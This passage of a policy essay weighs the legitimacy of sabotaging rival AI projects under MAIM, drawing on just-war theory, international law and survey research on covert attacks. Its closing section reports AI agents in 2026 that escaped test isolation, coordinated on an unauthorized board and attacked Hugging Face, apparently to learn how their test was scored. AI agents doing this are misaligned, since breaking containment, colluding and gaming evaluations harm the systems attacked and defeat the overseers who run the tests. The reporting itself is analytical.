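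Buchanan and Keohane mention a defence of the veto by the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared it to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought it was safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers are in sharp conflict. His argument applies to a strike on a Chinese or American data centre. If the other members could outvote China and authorize the bombing, the attack would be lawful, but China might still retaliate.

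Buchanan and Keohane propose that when the Security Council is blocked, a state could take its case to a coalition of democracies instead. This might work against a weak dictatorship, but China would have no vote and would probably treat the coalition as a hostile alliance. The United States would be the coalition's most powerful member, so the coalition would also be poorly placed to authorize force against an American project.

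A vote in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could at least show what other countries thought. Under a 1950 resolution, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and the resolution mentions armed force only for cases where a state has already broken the peace or committed aggression. An AI project would not normally meet that condition.

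The UN panel suggested a simpler way to expose a selfish veto. Council members would first hold an "indicative" vote, which would have no legal effect but would make each member state its position publicly. If 14 members supported an attack and only the target objected, the attacker would have a much better claim to legitimacy, though the attack would still be illegal once the target cast its veto. If 14 members opposed it, the attacker could hardly claim to be acting for the world. A government with months to act could ask for such a vote before attacking, but neither MAIM nor the draft treaty would require it to.

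## Whether mutual vulnerability makes the threat legitimate

A defender of MAIM could say that the standoff is legitimate in its own right, whatever the Security Council does. If the United States and China can each disable the other's most dangerous AI project, neither has to obey the other and both face the same threat. Nobody voted for this arrangement, but it may be fairer than a race that one of them wins.

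That defence combines three arguments, which Hendrycks and his co-authors make only in part. One is that mutual sabotage gives each side a veto. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could dictate to everyone else, and the veto keeps any state from reaching that position. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they describe the threat of sabotage as "an effort to maintain some balance of power", though they don't call it a veto.

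Another argument is that the threat is fair if it is reciprocal, since a state that leaves its own data centres unfortified accepts the same exposure it imposes on its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends leaving data centres vulnerable to make the standoff more stable. The fairness argument is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper.

The remaining argument is defence of others. A runaway AI would endanger billions of people who never agreed to the risk, so a state that sabotages a reckless project protects them as well as itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even the allies of a state that began a recursion would have good reason to be gravely concerned, but they use this to support a claim of self-defence. Extending that claim to people in other countries is again a reconstruction.

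### A veto with few rules

Unlike a Security Council veto, which is public and leaves things as they were, a veto by sabotage destroys somebody's work, and the state responsible may deny having done it and does not have to explain itself to anyone. That state could also sabotage a safe project that would merely have made its rival richer.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer examines the old idea of attacking to preserve a balance of power. His example is the War of the Spanish Succession, which England and its allies fought to keep France from gaining control of Spain's empire. Supporters of such wars argued that the balance protected everyone's liberty, and that fighting early would do less damage than fighting later. Walzer rejects the argument because power is always shifting, so states that acted on it would fight constantly. He would let a state strike first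 only if its enemy had shown an intent to injure it, was actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A rival's recursion might meet the last condition, but a rival that has no plan to attack anyone does not meet the first.

MAIM's defenders can reply that superintelligence is different because the shift in power might be permanent. Europe could form a new coalition against France in every generation, but other states might never get a second chance against a state with superintelligence. If that forecast is right, Walzer's advice to wait is much less attractive. But the argument applies to domination by anyone, including the saboteur. If the United States disables China's project and continues its own, it ends the balance it claimed to protect.

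Permission to attack first can also create the danger it is meant to remove. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), the philosopher Henry Shue develops an objection that David Luban, also a philosopher, had drawn from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. Where states understand that striking first is forbidden, each can usually wait safely, and knowing that its rival can do the same makes waiting safer still. Once preventive attacks are acceptable, each state has to fear that the other will attack it in self-defence, and that fear is itself a reason to attack.

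Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill regardless of what anyone does, since nobody can provoke them further. MAIM, by contrast, is designed for a fairly rational government that changes its behaviour when threatened. A policy of preventive attack is also most likely to alarm that kind of government.

Shue's reasoning suggests a way to limit this effect. If attackers name a narrow class of targets and never hit anything else, everyone outside that class has little reason to fear them. A rule that let states sabotage only recursions would therefore be less dangerous than a general licence for preventive war, provided governments could tell when a recursion had begun.

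### Exposure is not consent

MAIM is supposed to work as soon as states recognize that they are vulnerable. But a state can recognize this danger without accepting it, just as two neighbours who could burn down each other's houses have not agreed to let each other do it.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted vulnerability by agreement in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but no such agreement exists for data centres. The treaty provided for a review every five years and allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

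Even the 1972 treaty would be an incomplete model, because the two governments agreed to remain open to retaliation but neither gave the other permission to strike first. If Washington and Beijing promised not to fortify their data centres, they would be agreeing to remain vulnerable, but they would need a separate clause to permit sabotage.

It also matters who gives consent. A government can agree to limits on its own laboratories, but most frontier projects belong to companies, and the people who work there or rent the servers may object. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan notes that some of his colleagues think soldiers consent to becoming targets once a war begins. He knows of nobody who thinks soldiers consent to a surprise attack on their bases in peacetime, and engineers at a private company have agreed to even less than soldiers have.

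Reciprocity is still a useful test of good faith. An American official who wants to sabotage any Chinese attempt at recursive self-improvement should be able to say whether China may sabotage an American one. An official who says no is claiming a privilege for the United States. "Superintelligence Strategy," which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is consistent on this point because its reasoning applies to both countries. But a consistent rule can still permit attacks on people who have done nothing to deserve them.

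### Whether developers have made themselves liable

An attack can be justified without consent if its targets have lost their right not to be attacked. McMahan calls this liability. Someone who culpably threatens another person's life, for example, is liable to be killed if nothing less would stop the threat and killing is proportionate to it. Liability applies only when the harm serves to prevent something worse, because it is not a form of punishment.

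Preventive attacks are hard to justify this way, because liability depends on what people have done or are doing, whereas prevention concerns what they may do later. McMahan thinks planning can sometimes be enough to make someone liable. If a man who is considering a murder raises his intended victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10%, and he can only be stopped now, the victim should not have to bear that risk for his sake. In a preventive war, though, the planners are political leaders, and most of those killed are soldiers who may know nothing of the plan.

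McMahan argues that such soldiers can nevertheless be liable if they chose to join the army, would obey an order to fight, and will soon be ordered to fight an unjust war unless someone prevents it. AI researchers clearly meet the first condition, or something close to it, because they chose their jobs, usually under less pressure than many soldiers face. They are less certain to obey, since they swear no oath and can resign without going to prison. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Someone would have to be about to use the AI for a wrongful attack, and building a powerful system doesn't prove that. McMahan can cite a long history of soldiers obeying orders, but no government has had a superintelligence, so there is no record of what governments do with one.

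The fear of losing control fits another of McMahan's examples better. A careful driver on her way to the cinema loses control in a freak event, and the car heads towards a pedestrian who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks he may kill her. She is not to blame, but she chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk of killing someone. A developer that started a recursion without a reliable way to control it would be taking a much larger risk, perhaps for equally self-interested reasons.

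The pedestrian, however, acts when the car is already coming at him. He would not have been justified in shooting the driver as she left home just because some drivers crash. Starting a recursion might be like leaving home or swerving towards the pavement, depending on how likely the developer is to lose control and whether anyone could still intervene afterwards. McMahan also acknowledges that not everyone shares his judgement about the driver.

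Luban would probably not accept the comparison as grounds for war. In the abstract to a Russian translation of his 2004 article *Preventive War* (Luban 2016), he excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's intentional actions, because a doctrine that covered them would justify too many wars. On the most natural reading, this rules out war to prevent an accident, however large. A defender of MAIM could object that the developer starts the recursion on purpose, even without intending the disaster. But people also conduct risky virus research on purpose, and a doctrine that permitted war over every deliberate gamble would be very broad.

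Luban also excludes threats to a state's economic interest in a higher standard of living. A government that feared only that a rival's AI would make the rival richer would therefore have no case. The domination that Hendrycks and Khoja describe is different, but an intelligence service might struggle to tell whether a rival was seeking wealth or domination.

If the people under attack are not liable, the attacker has to argue necessity. McMahan explains that such an attack wrongs its victims even if it is justified, and they are entitled to compensation. An attacker that intentionally kills people who are not liable has to save many more lives than it takes, after allowing for the chance that the feared harm would never have happened. He thinks only harms that are "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" could meet this standard in a preventive war.

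Unlike most threats that governments cite, a runaway superintelligence could be that serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombing a data centre would kill 50 people and carry a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million. The expected death toll is about one million. If a runaway AI would kill eight billion people and the bombing had a 50% chance of preventing this, the attack would save more lives than it took, on average, as long as the chance of the AI disaster was above 0.025%. If the attacker had to save ten times as many lives as it took, the threshold would be 0.25%, or one in 400.

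Such a test would restrain few people who took the danger seriously, and a careless estimate could start a war. The assumed 50% is also generous, since another developer might then take the same risk.

Liability is easier to establish for milder measures. Most sabotage would kill nobody, and a company can presumably become liable to lose a training run more easily than its employees can become liable to lose their lives. But even bloodless sabotage might lead to a war that killed mostly people who had nothing to do with AI, and the saboteur has to weigh those possible deaths before acting.

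### States that cannot sabotage anyone

Few countries could disable a frontier AI project in the United States or China, so under MAIM, vulnerability is mutual at most between the great powers.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes two ways a lead in AI could change the balance between states. If AGI could disable nuclear arsenals, the country that had it could demand tribute from others or annex their territory. If arsenals survived, an AGI superpower would probably avoid invading a nuclear-armed country but could fight proxy wars elsewhere with little to fear. A country without nuclear weapons is in danger either way. It may need protection more than China or America does, but it lacks the means to protect itself through sabotage.

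A three-country example shows how much this matters. The United States and China can each sabotage the other, and Kenya can sabotage neither. An American project has a 95% chance of working and a 5% chance of escaping control, which would cost every country 1,000. If the project works, the United States gains 100, Kenya gains 10, and China loses 100 because it falls under American domination. Sabotage would certainly stop the project but carries a 2% chance of a war that would also cost every country 1,000.

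| | Project goes ahead | China sabotages it | China and the United States both benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +45 | −20 | +45 |
| China | −145 | −20 | +45 |
| Kenya | −40.5 | −20 | −40.5 |

China sabotages the project to save itself, and Kenya also benefits. This is the most convincing case for sabotage as the defence of others, but Kenya is protected only while China and the United States are enemies. Suppose the United States offers China an equal share, so that each gains 100 if the project works. China then has no reason to use its veto, the project goes ahead, and Kenya again expects to lose 40.5. If 20 countries are in Kenya's position, the project leaves the world 720 worse off on balance, although both states with a veto support it.

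Kenya might also object to being rescued. It could doubt that the AI was dangerous and consider a war the greater risk. Someone who defends a stranger from an attacker can usually assume that the stranger wants help, but not if the stranger says no. A saboteur often has time to ask other countries, and if it claims to act for them without asking, it is only guessing at what they want.

The great powers are not equally exposed either. The leading country has the most to lose from a rule that permits sabotage of the most advanced projects, because its project will usually reach the red line first. A country far behind gives up little by accepting the same rule, so its willingness to be vulnerable is weaker evidence that the rule is fair. The lagging country can reply that the leader also creates most of the risk.

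Some nuclear powers may have no practical way to block rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Goldstein and Salib describe other desperate measures, including systems that would launch nuclear weapons automatically unless someone kept cancelling the launch. A weaker state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile at once and cause a nuclear winter. Either measure would threaten the whole world, including countries that had no part in the race, because one country feared AI.

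### What nuclear ethics can lend to MAIM

Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence have long asked whether a state may threaten an act that would be terribly wrong to carry out. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer reluctantly concludes that threatening to destroy an enemy's cities may be defensible while nothing else prevents a nuclear attack, though he thinks destroying them would be a great crime. The theologian Paul Ramsey had compared deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars so that everyone would drive carefully. Walzer replied that, unlike the babies, people who live under the nuclear threat are free to go about their lives.

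MAIM does better than MAD in one respect, because it mostly threatens machines instead of cities. But it is designed to limit the daily work of people in a rival country's laboratories, so Walzer's reply to Ramsey supports MAIM less than it supports MAD.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. In his view, a government may be right to make a sincere threat of retaliation if the threat is very likely to prevent an enormous and unjust attack, even though retaliating after deterrence had failed would kill innocent people for no purpose.

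Sabotage under MAIM would have a purpose even after deterrence failed, because it could still stop the project. MAIM's supporters therefore have less need of Kavka's paradox. It also helps them less, because his defence of the threat depends on the government probably never having to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply increasingly severe measures to a rival that refuses to stop, so some sabotage is part of the plan. That makes the threat hard to defend unless the sabotage is justified too.

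In their 1983 pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the Catholic bishops of the United States accepted nuclear deterrence only on strict conditions. They said it should exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, that states should seek sufficient rather than superior forces, and that deterrence had to be a step towards disarmament. They also opposed weapons that would be useful mainly for striking first. Of these conditions, MAIM comes closest to meeting the one on disarmament, because the standoff is meant to lead to verified agreements. It fits badly with the bishops' objection to first-strike weapons, because a saboteur has to act before its rival does.

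The Church's acceptance did not last. In 2017 the Vatican joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and Pope Francis condemned even possessing them. A threat that people tolerate as a temporary measure can lose its justification if the promised progress never comes. MAIM's supporters should expect the same scrutiny if "some years" of sabotage turn into decades.

The nuclear ban treaty also shows most clearly how states that take no part in nuclear deterrence judge it. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, which forbids both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and nearly all the countries that rely on American nuclear protection stayed away. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the only vote against the treaty.

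The vote shows that many countries had lived alongside mutual deterrence for decades without accepting it, though it does not prove that deterrence is wrong or bind the nuclear powers. These countries might judge MAIM differently, since an AI race would endanger them too and sabotage might stop it. But silence from Kenya or Brazil about MAIM today is no more a sign of agreement than silence about nuclear weapons would have been in 1960.

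### Inspections accepted under threat

Hendrycks and Khoja write that reluctant states can be "pressured through deterrence into stabilizing win-win arrangements", and they see the threat of sabotage as helping to support "legitimately enforceable agreements". If a state accepted inspections under this pressure, its consent might answer the objection that nobody has agreed to MAIM.

The law of treaties limits the legal effect of such consent. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. In March 1939, for example, the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed a declaration that put his country under German control after Germany threatened to bomb Prague. An agreement obtained this way today would have no legal force from the start, so the victim would not need a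 right to cancel it.

If the United States told China to admit inspectors or lose its data centres to air strikes, Article 52 would probably apply, because the strikes would be unlawful without Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence. A threat to withhold chips would fall outside the rule. When diplomats negotiated the Convention, some developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure, but the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning it. A threat to spoil a training run with software probably falls outside the rule as well, if the operation would not amount to force.

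General fear would not void an agreement. In a fisheries dispute with Britain in 1973, Iceland hinted that it had made an earlier agreement under pressure from the British navy. The International Court of Justice said that an agreement concluded under the threat of force is void, but it would not accept a vague charge without evidence. The superpowers negotiated the ABM Treaty while aiming nuclear missiles at each other, but neither said it would launch them if the other refused to sign.

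A "win-win" arrangement needs pressure, probably because each side wants joint restraint but doubts that the other will comply. A threat that applied equally to both could reassure them, as a fine for littering can reassure people who would all prefer a clean park. This works only if both sides have a real choice about the terms and both submit to inspection. If only one side can make a believable threat, the result is closer to surrender, and the weaker state has reason to leave as soon as its defences improve. If the treaty was void from the start, that state can leave without breaking any promise.

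### When the argument would be stronger

An explicit agreement would do the most to make the threat legitimate. The United States and China could specify which research they forbid, who decides whether a violation has occurred, and what each may then do to the other's facilities. Regional organizations have made similar agreements. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity if its Assembly of heads of state so decides. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union would also need the Security Council's approval, but a member could hardly claim that it never accepted the principle. An AI agreement could avoid much of that dispute by permitting only measures short of force, such as cutting a site's network connection.

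The rule would also have to apply to the enforcer's own projects. Before the United States disabled a Chinese recursion, it would have to stop its own and let the same inspectors confirm that it had. The sabotage would then no longer give the United States the lead. The leading country would give up the most, so it might ask for something in return, such as access to any benefits from a later joint project.

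States without a veto would need another way to take part in decisions. The great powers are unlikely to let 20 smaller countries block every decision, but they could give these countries the right to demand an inspection and to hear the evidence before an attack that might harm them. In the three-country example, Kenya could then challenge a dangerous project even after the United States and China had agreed to share its profits. Kenya's objection might not stop the two powers, but they could no longer claim to be acting on its behalf.

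An impartial review after each attack, as Buchanan and Keohane propose, could also identify innocent victims who were owed compensation. A saboteur that expected to compensate the hospitals and businesses that lost service would have reason to choose a narrower method. A secret saboteur could not pay without revealing itself, so the agreement would have to require disclosure by a fixed date.

Finally, the permission to sabotage should expire. When the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty, they also signed an interim agreement that limited their offensive missiles for five years while they negotiated something more lasting. A similar time limit on sabotage would force governments to defend the arrangement again or replace it with inspections and shared controls. However, a state could secretly prepare to start a recursion on the day the agreement lapsed. Negotiators could reduce that danger by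 letting only the permission expire, while keeping the ban on recursions and the inspectors' right of access.

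## How targets and third parties interpret such attacks

None of the attackers in these six cases had the UN Security Council's approval, but other countries reacted to them very differently:

| Attack | Authority claimed | Openness | Security Council | Target's reaction | Third parties' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Self-defence | Announced | Condemned Israel unanimously | Appealed to the Council; began a secret weapons programme | Even the United States voted to condemn Israel |
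| Al Kibar, 2007 | None | Unacknowledged until 2018 | No resolution | Denied having a reactor | The IAEA's board reported Syria |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | None | Unclaimed | No resolution | Played down the damage | No state called it a use of force |
| Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence and defence of Israel | Announced | No condemnation | Fired missiles at a US base; restricted inspectors | Russia and China condemned the US strikes; European states pressed Iran |
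| Iran, from February 2026 | Self-defence | Announced | Condemned Iran's retaliation | Attacked Gulf states; closed the Strait of Hormuz | Many governments condemned the attack |
| Gulf data centres, 2026 | Claimed the sites served enemy forces | Announced | Condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states | The UAE and Bahrain attacked Iran | AWS told customers to leave the region |

Nobody claimed the attack on Al Kibar or the Stuxnet worm at the time, and neither led to a Security Council resolution or open retaliation. Each of the four announced attacks led to at least one of these. Secrecy may have protected the attackers, but other differences between the cases could also explain this. Syria was hiding its reactor, whereas Iraq had let inspectors in. The United States could veto a resolution against itself, and Iran had the missiles to hit back. The secret attacks were also much smaller than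 the war of 2026.

Even if each of those five differences, counting secrecy, were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, and there are only six cases. Attackers also tend to choose secrecy when they expect it to work. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus, 2024) points out that this can make denials look more effective than they are.

### The weapon, the damage and the doubt

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change one detail of an imaginary attack and keep the rest constant. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) tested whether Americans respond more to the weapon or to the damage. Slides published by NSI (2018), which appear to describe the same survey, list nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, using cyber, conventional or nuclear means, with effects that include economic damage and loss of life. Hedgecock and Sukin note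 in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) that people were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack that did the same harm. If that holds for AI, ruining a data centre through software would provoke weaker demands for retaliation than bombing it.

Hedgecock and Sukin offer a different explanation. Their survey experiment varied the weapon, the damage, how soon the victim discovered the attack, and how sure the victim was of who did it. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. Late discovery and doubt about the attacker's identity reduced that support, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. A cyberattack may therefore carry less risk of retaliation than a missile strike mainly because it is easier to hide.

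Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that severity did matter. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes their finding that support for harsher retaliation rises steadily with an attack's perceived severity, with no clear threshold. The two results may be compatible, because Leal and Musgrave measured perceived severity, which can differ from physical damage. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its future might consider the loss of one training run a disaster, even if nobody was hurt.

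Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, examined doubt about the attacker's identity more closely, with 2,025 American respondents. In a typical question, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence services might be 70% certain that China was behind one attack and 40% certain that Britain was behind another. Respondents chose whether to retaliate, and against whom. They were less willing to retaliate when the government was less certain, but the effect depended on which country was suspected. China and the United States would be each other's most obvious suspects after an attack on a leading AI project, so doubt might protect them less than it would a friendlier country.

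Experiments on ordinary military force suggest that people also care whether an attack is authorized. Grieco and colleagues (2011), surveying Americans, and Tago and Ikeda (2015), surveying people in Japan, found more support for American military action when the UN Security Council had approved it. Approval could therefore help an attacker at home and among its allies, but these surveys don't show that it would calm the people under attack. A covert saboteur also can't ask for a public vote without revealing its plan.

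### Denials that few people believe

Attackers often deny attacks that everyone suspects they carried out. To test whether this helps, Bloch and McManus told 954 Americans that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two American oil tankers. In one version Iran claimed responsibility, and in the other it denied involvement. The denial reduced the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for an air strike fell by 22%, and support for war by 19%.

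People who read the denial were less certain that Iran was guilty, worried less about America's reputation, and felt less insulted. Doubt about Iran's guilt explained about a third of the denial's effect. When the suspect was Qatar, a friendlier country, a denial reduced the desire for escalation about 1.5 times as much as it did for Iran.

In another version, Bloch and McManus added eyewitnesses, satellite images and intelligence from several governments. The effect of Iran's denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size, too small to meet their standard for a reliable result. Pischedda and Cheon had earlier found no significant effect when Russia denied an attack on a NATO base. A denial is therefore probably most useful in the first days, before investigators have much evidence. If damage to an AI model went unnoticed for months, the saboteur might gain more from the delay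 than from anything it said afterwards.

Other research suggests that deniable attacks can make some retaliation more likely. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports a survey of 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets read about either an armed attack or a cyberattack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor. About 41% chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5% after an armed attack.

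That comparison exaggerates the difference. Sukin and Hedgecock counted an armed reply to a cyberattack as escalation, but counted the same reply to an armed attack only if it was aimed at a higher-level target. Cadets who picked replies at random would have escalated 43% of the time after a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group and 29% of the time after an armed attack by the same group. The cadets actually escalated 54% and 9% of the time. Chance would therefore account for 14 points of the 45-point gap, so a large difference remains.

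The cadets also preferred milder retaliation against deniable attacks. 27% wanted to use armed force against Iran when the Iranian army was responsible, but only 7% did when the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored. Yet 71% of the cadets who read the second version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Many said they wanted to discourage another attack without starting a larger war.

A third of the cadets still wanted to answer a cyberattack with armed force, which is worrying for anyone who expects covert sabotage of AI to stay in cyberspace. But the hypothetical cyberattack had caused 12 casualties, and most sabotage of a training run would cause none. Sukin and Hedgecock also chose Iran as the attacker partly because it has no nuclear weapons, which made armed retaliation a realistic option. The cadets might have been more cautious about retaliating against China, which does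 have nuclear weapons.

### What outsiders believe

A government whose AI project has been sabotaged may be sure who did it and still fail to convince others. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (*Can you have it both ways?*, 2024) had 402 Americans read about an imaginary terrorist attack on either the United States or a foreign country. Intelligence and media reports named a likely culprit. When nobody claimed the attack, 51% of those who read about an attack on the United States confidently blamed that suspect, compared with 34% of those who read about a foreign one. Only about 100 people read each version, so the true gap could plausibly be about 4 to 30 points.

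There was no significant gap when the suspected group claimed responsibility. Pischedda and colleagues attribute part of the gap in the unclaimed case to anger, which makes people more certain and more eager to blame someone. They think officials would react much like the public.

Bloch and McManus expect outsiders to have another reason for doubt, because a country that wants to stay out can use uncertainty as an excuse. If an unclaimed operation destroyed a Chinese AI project, Beijing might be confident enough about who did it to retaliate while its trading partners were still asking for proof. Those partners could then see China's response as the first act of aggression, while secrecy protected the original attacker from criticism.

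### From survey respondents to leaders

None of these experiments concerned an attack on an AI project. The closest evidence is probably the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, in which players often sabotaged each other's projects and kept racing. Players in an exercise can try out an attack without risking a real war, and people answering a survey have even less at stake.

Leaders usually have better intelligence than the public, so an implausible denial should leave them with less doubt about who was responsible. But Bloch and McManus expect leaders to care about reputation and insults at least as much as the public does. A denial might therefore still help a leader who wants to avoid a fight, because it makes an attack look less like a public challenge.

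War games offer some evidence that players in official roles can show restraint. In games reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players representing Beijing tended to gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically instead of launching offensive cyber operations. In the researchers' survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted a more aggressive response.

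West Point cadets know more about military force than most survey respondents, but they are future junior officers. Sukin and Hedgecock note that such officers may influence small-scale retaliation in the field but are unlikely to make strategic decisions. A president deciding how to respond to the loss of a national AI project would be under much greater pressure. According to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, scholars agree that a militarized crisis involves important national stakes, a higher risk of war and little time. An attack on a project close to a recursion could easily create all three conditions.

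Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Americans. It may help predict how the United States would react to Chinese sabotage, but it is a weaker guide to how China would react to American sabotage. Bloch and McManus think public opinion matters most in democracies, but that authoritarian governments can't always ignore it.

### Two theories of secrecy

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes tacitly cooperate to hide covert action. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. The US government knew but also kept quiet, because publicity would have increased pressure for a wider war. In Carson's theory, the target may know exactly what happened, and secrecy mainly keeps the public and other governments from demanding escalation.

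Michael Poznansky, another political scientist, argues in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) that governments intervene covertly when they have no good legal excuse, because openly violating the rule against intervention, which they publicly accept, would make them look hypocritical. Such secrecy can be useful even if the target is too weak to retaliate.

The attack on Al Kibar fits both theories. Israel's silence let Syria avoid a public confrontation, and it meant Israel did not have to repeat the claim of self-defence that the Security Council had rejected in 1981. Iran's attempts to play down Stuxnet look more like the cooperation Carson describes, though Iran may simply have been embarrassed. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Abramson and Baram, which found that states try to save face and avoid escalation after cyberattacks even when they are confident they know who was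 responsible.

If Carson is right, secret sabotage is safest when the target can pretend that nothing happened. Under MAIM, however, Hendrycks and colleagues want every side to know the escalation ladder and believe that its rivals will use it. After years of public threats, few people would believe a government that blamed a ruined training run on a software fault. Publicity would therefore make the threat more credible but also make it harder for the target to back down quietly.

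Private companies make this kind of silence even harder to maintain. An army can classify the loss of an aircraft, but an AI company has staff who may talk and investors who want to know why its next model is late. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that these companies' interests may differ from their governments'. A company might publicize an attack to excuse its poor results, even if its government wanted to keep it quiet.

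If Poznansky is right, covert sabotage suggests that the attacker still expects others to consider intervention unlawful. That weakens the argument that states are coming to accept attacks on AI projects, because a government that thought the rules had changed would have less reason to hide what it did.

### Three readings of one attack

Suppose somebody destroys the cooling system of China's leading AI data centre, and Beijing has good evidence that the United States did it. Beijing could read the attack as a limited warning, the start of a wider attack, or an attempt to secure an American monopoly on superintelligence.

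If the attack is a warning, China can protect itself by giving up the dangerous research. But it would have to know which research prompted the attack and believe that stopping would prevent another. Lonergan explains that deterrence needs this kind of reassurance, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. She also doubts that a state can clearly warn about a future AI capability it can't yet describe.

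A cyberattack may be a particularly poor way to deliver such a message. NSI's slides report no evidence from war games that cyber operations are effective signals, partly because players find it hard to link an action to its effect. The attacker could explain the attack privately, but it would then have to admit responsibility. Deniability also makes reassurance harder, because a government that denies carrying out attacks cannot easily promise to stop them.

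The second possibility, a wider attack, is the most dangerous in the short term. Once China finds intruders in one network, it may have to assume they are in others. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack, for example by mistaking spying for sabotage or by finding malware that had spread accidentally from ordinary systems to nuclear-related ones. The article is about conventional wars, but an operation against an AI project could lead to the same mistakes, especially if the intruders reached the project through a power or communications network that the armed forces also used.

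Beliefs about AI could make this reading more likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger may come from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. In that period, Beijing would not know whether the United States had destroyed the data centre to slow China down or because an American system was nearly ready for use against it.

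If the United States stopped its own project after the attack, Beijing would have some evidence that it only wanted to prevent a dangerous technology. If it kept building, the third reading, a bid for monopoly, would gain force. With invented numbers, suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack is a warning, a 20% chance that it is the start of something wider, and a 30% chance that it is a bid for monopoly. Suppose also that an attacker would keep building its own AI half the time if it was only giving a warning, three-quarters of the time if it was planning a wider attack, and always if it wanted a monopoly. What the attacker does next then changes Beijing's estimates considerably:

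| Reading | Before | Attacker keeps building | Attacker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited warning | 50% | 36% | 83% |
| Start of a wider attack | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Bid for monopoly | 30% | 43% | 0% |

China's best response depends on how it interprets the attack. Giving up the research might end the danger if the attack was a warning, but if it was a bid for monopoly, giving up would help the United States win, so China would have reason to hide its next project and work faster. China might also see a pause as a trick unless inspectors could confirm it.

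An attacker that wanted a monopoly would have little reason to let inspectors in. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the United States and China might accept mutual monitoring if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a large lead could bring a durable and decisive advantage, the leading country would have no incentive to take part, because monitoring would warn its rival. Someone who believes MAIM's account of superintelligence therefore has reason to suspect an attacker's motives.

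Third parties can notice a double standard too. When the Security Council condemned the attack on Osirak, it also urged Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre while its own companies kept training larger models, other governments would have reason to ask why American companies didn't face the same limits, even if those governments also feared Chinese superintelligence.

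### An intrusion that nobody ordered

All three readings assume that a government ordered the attack. But in 2026, AI laboratories' agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into outside systems without orders from any government. One of those systems was an Australian government portal.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated it in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board during a test of their hacking skills, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

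The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. Anthropic took longer to find breaches by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company had disclosed three that occurred during badly configured tests, some dating back to April.

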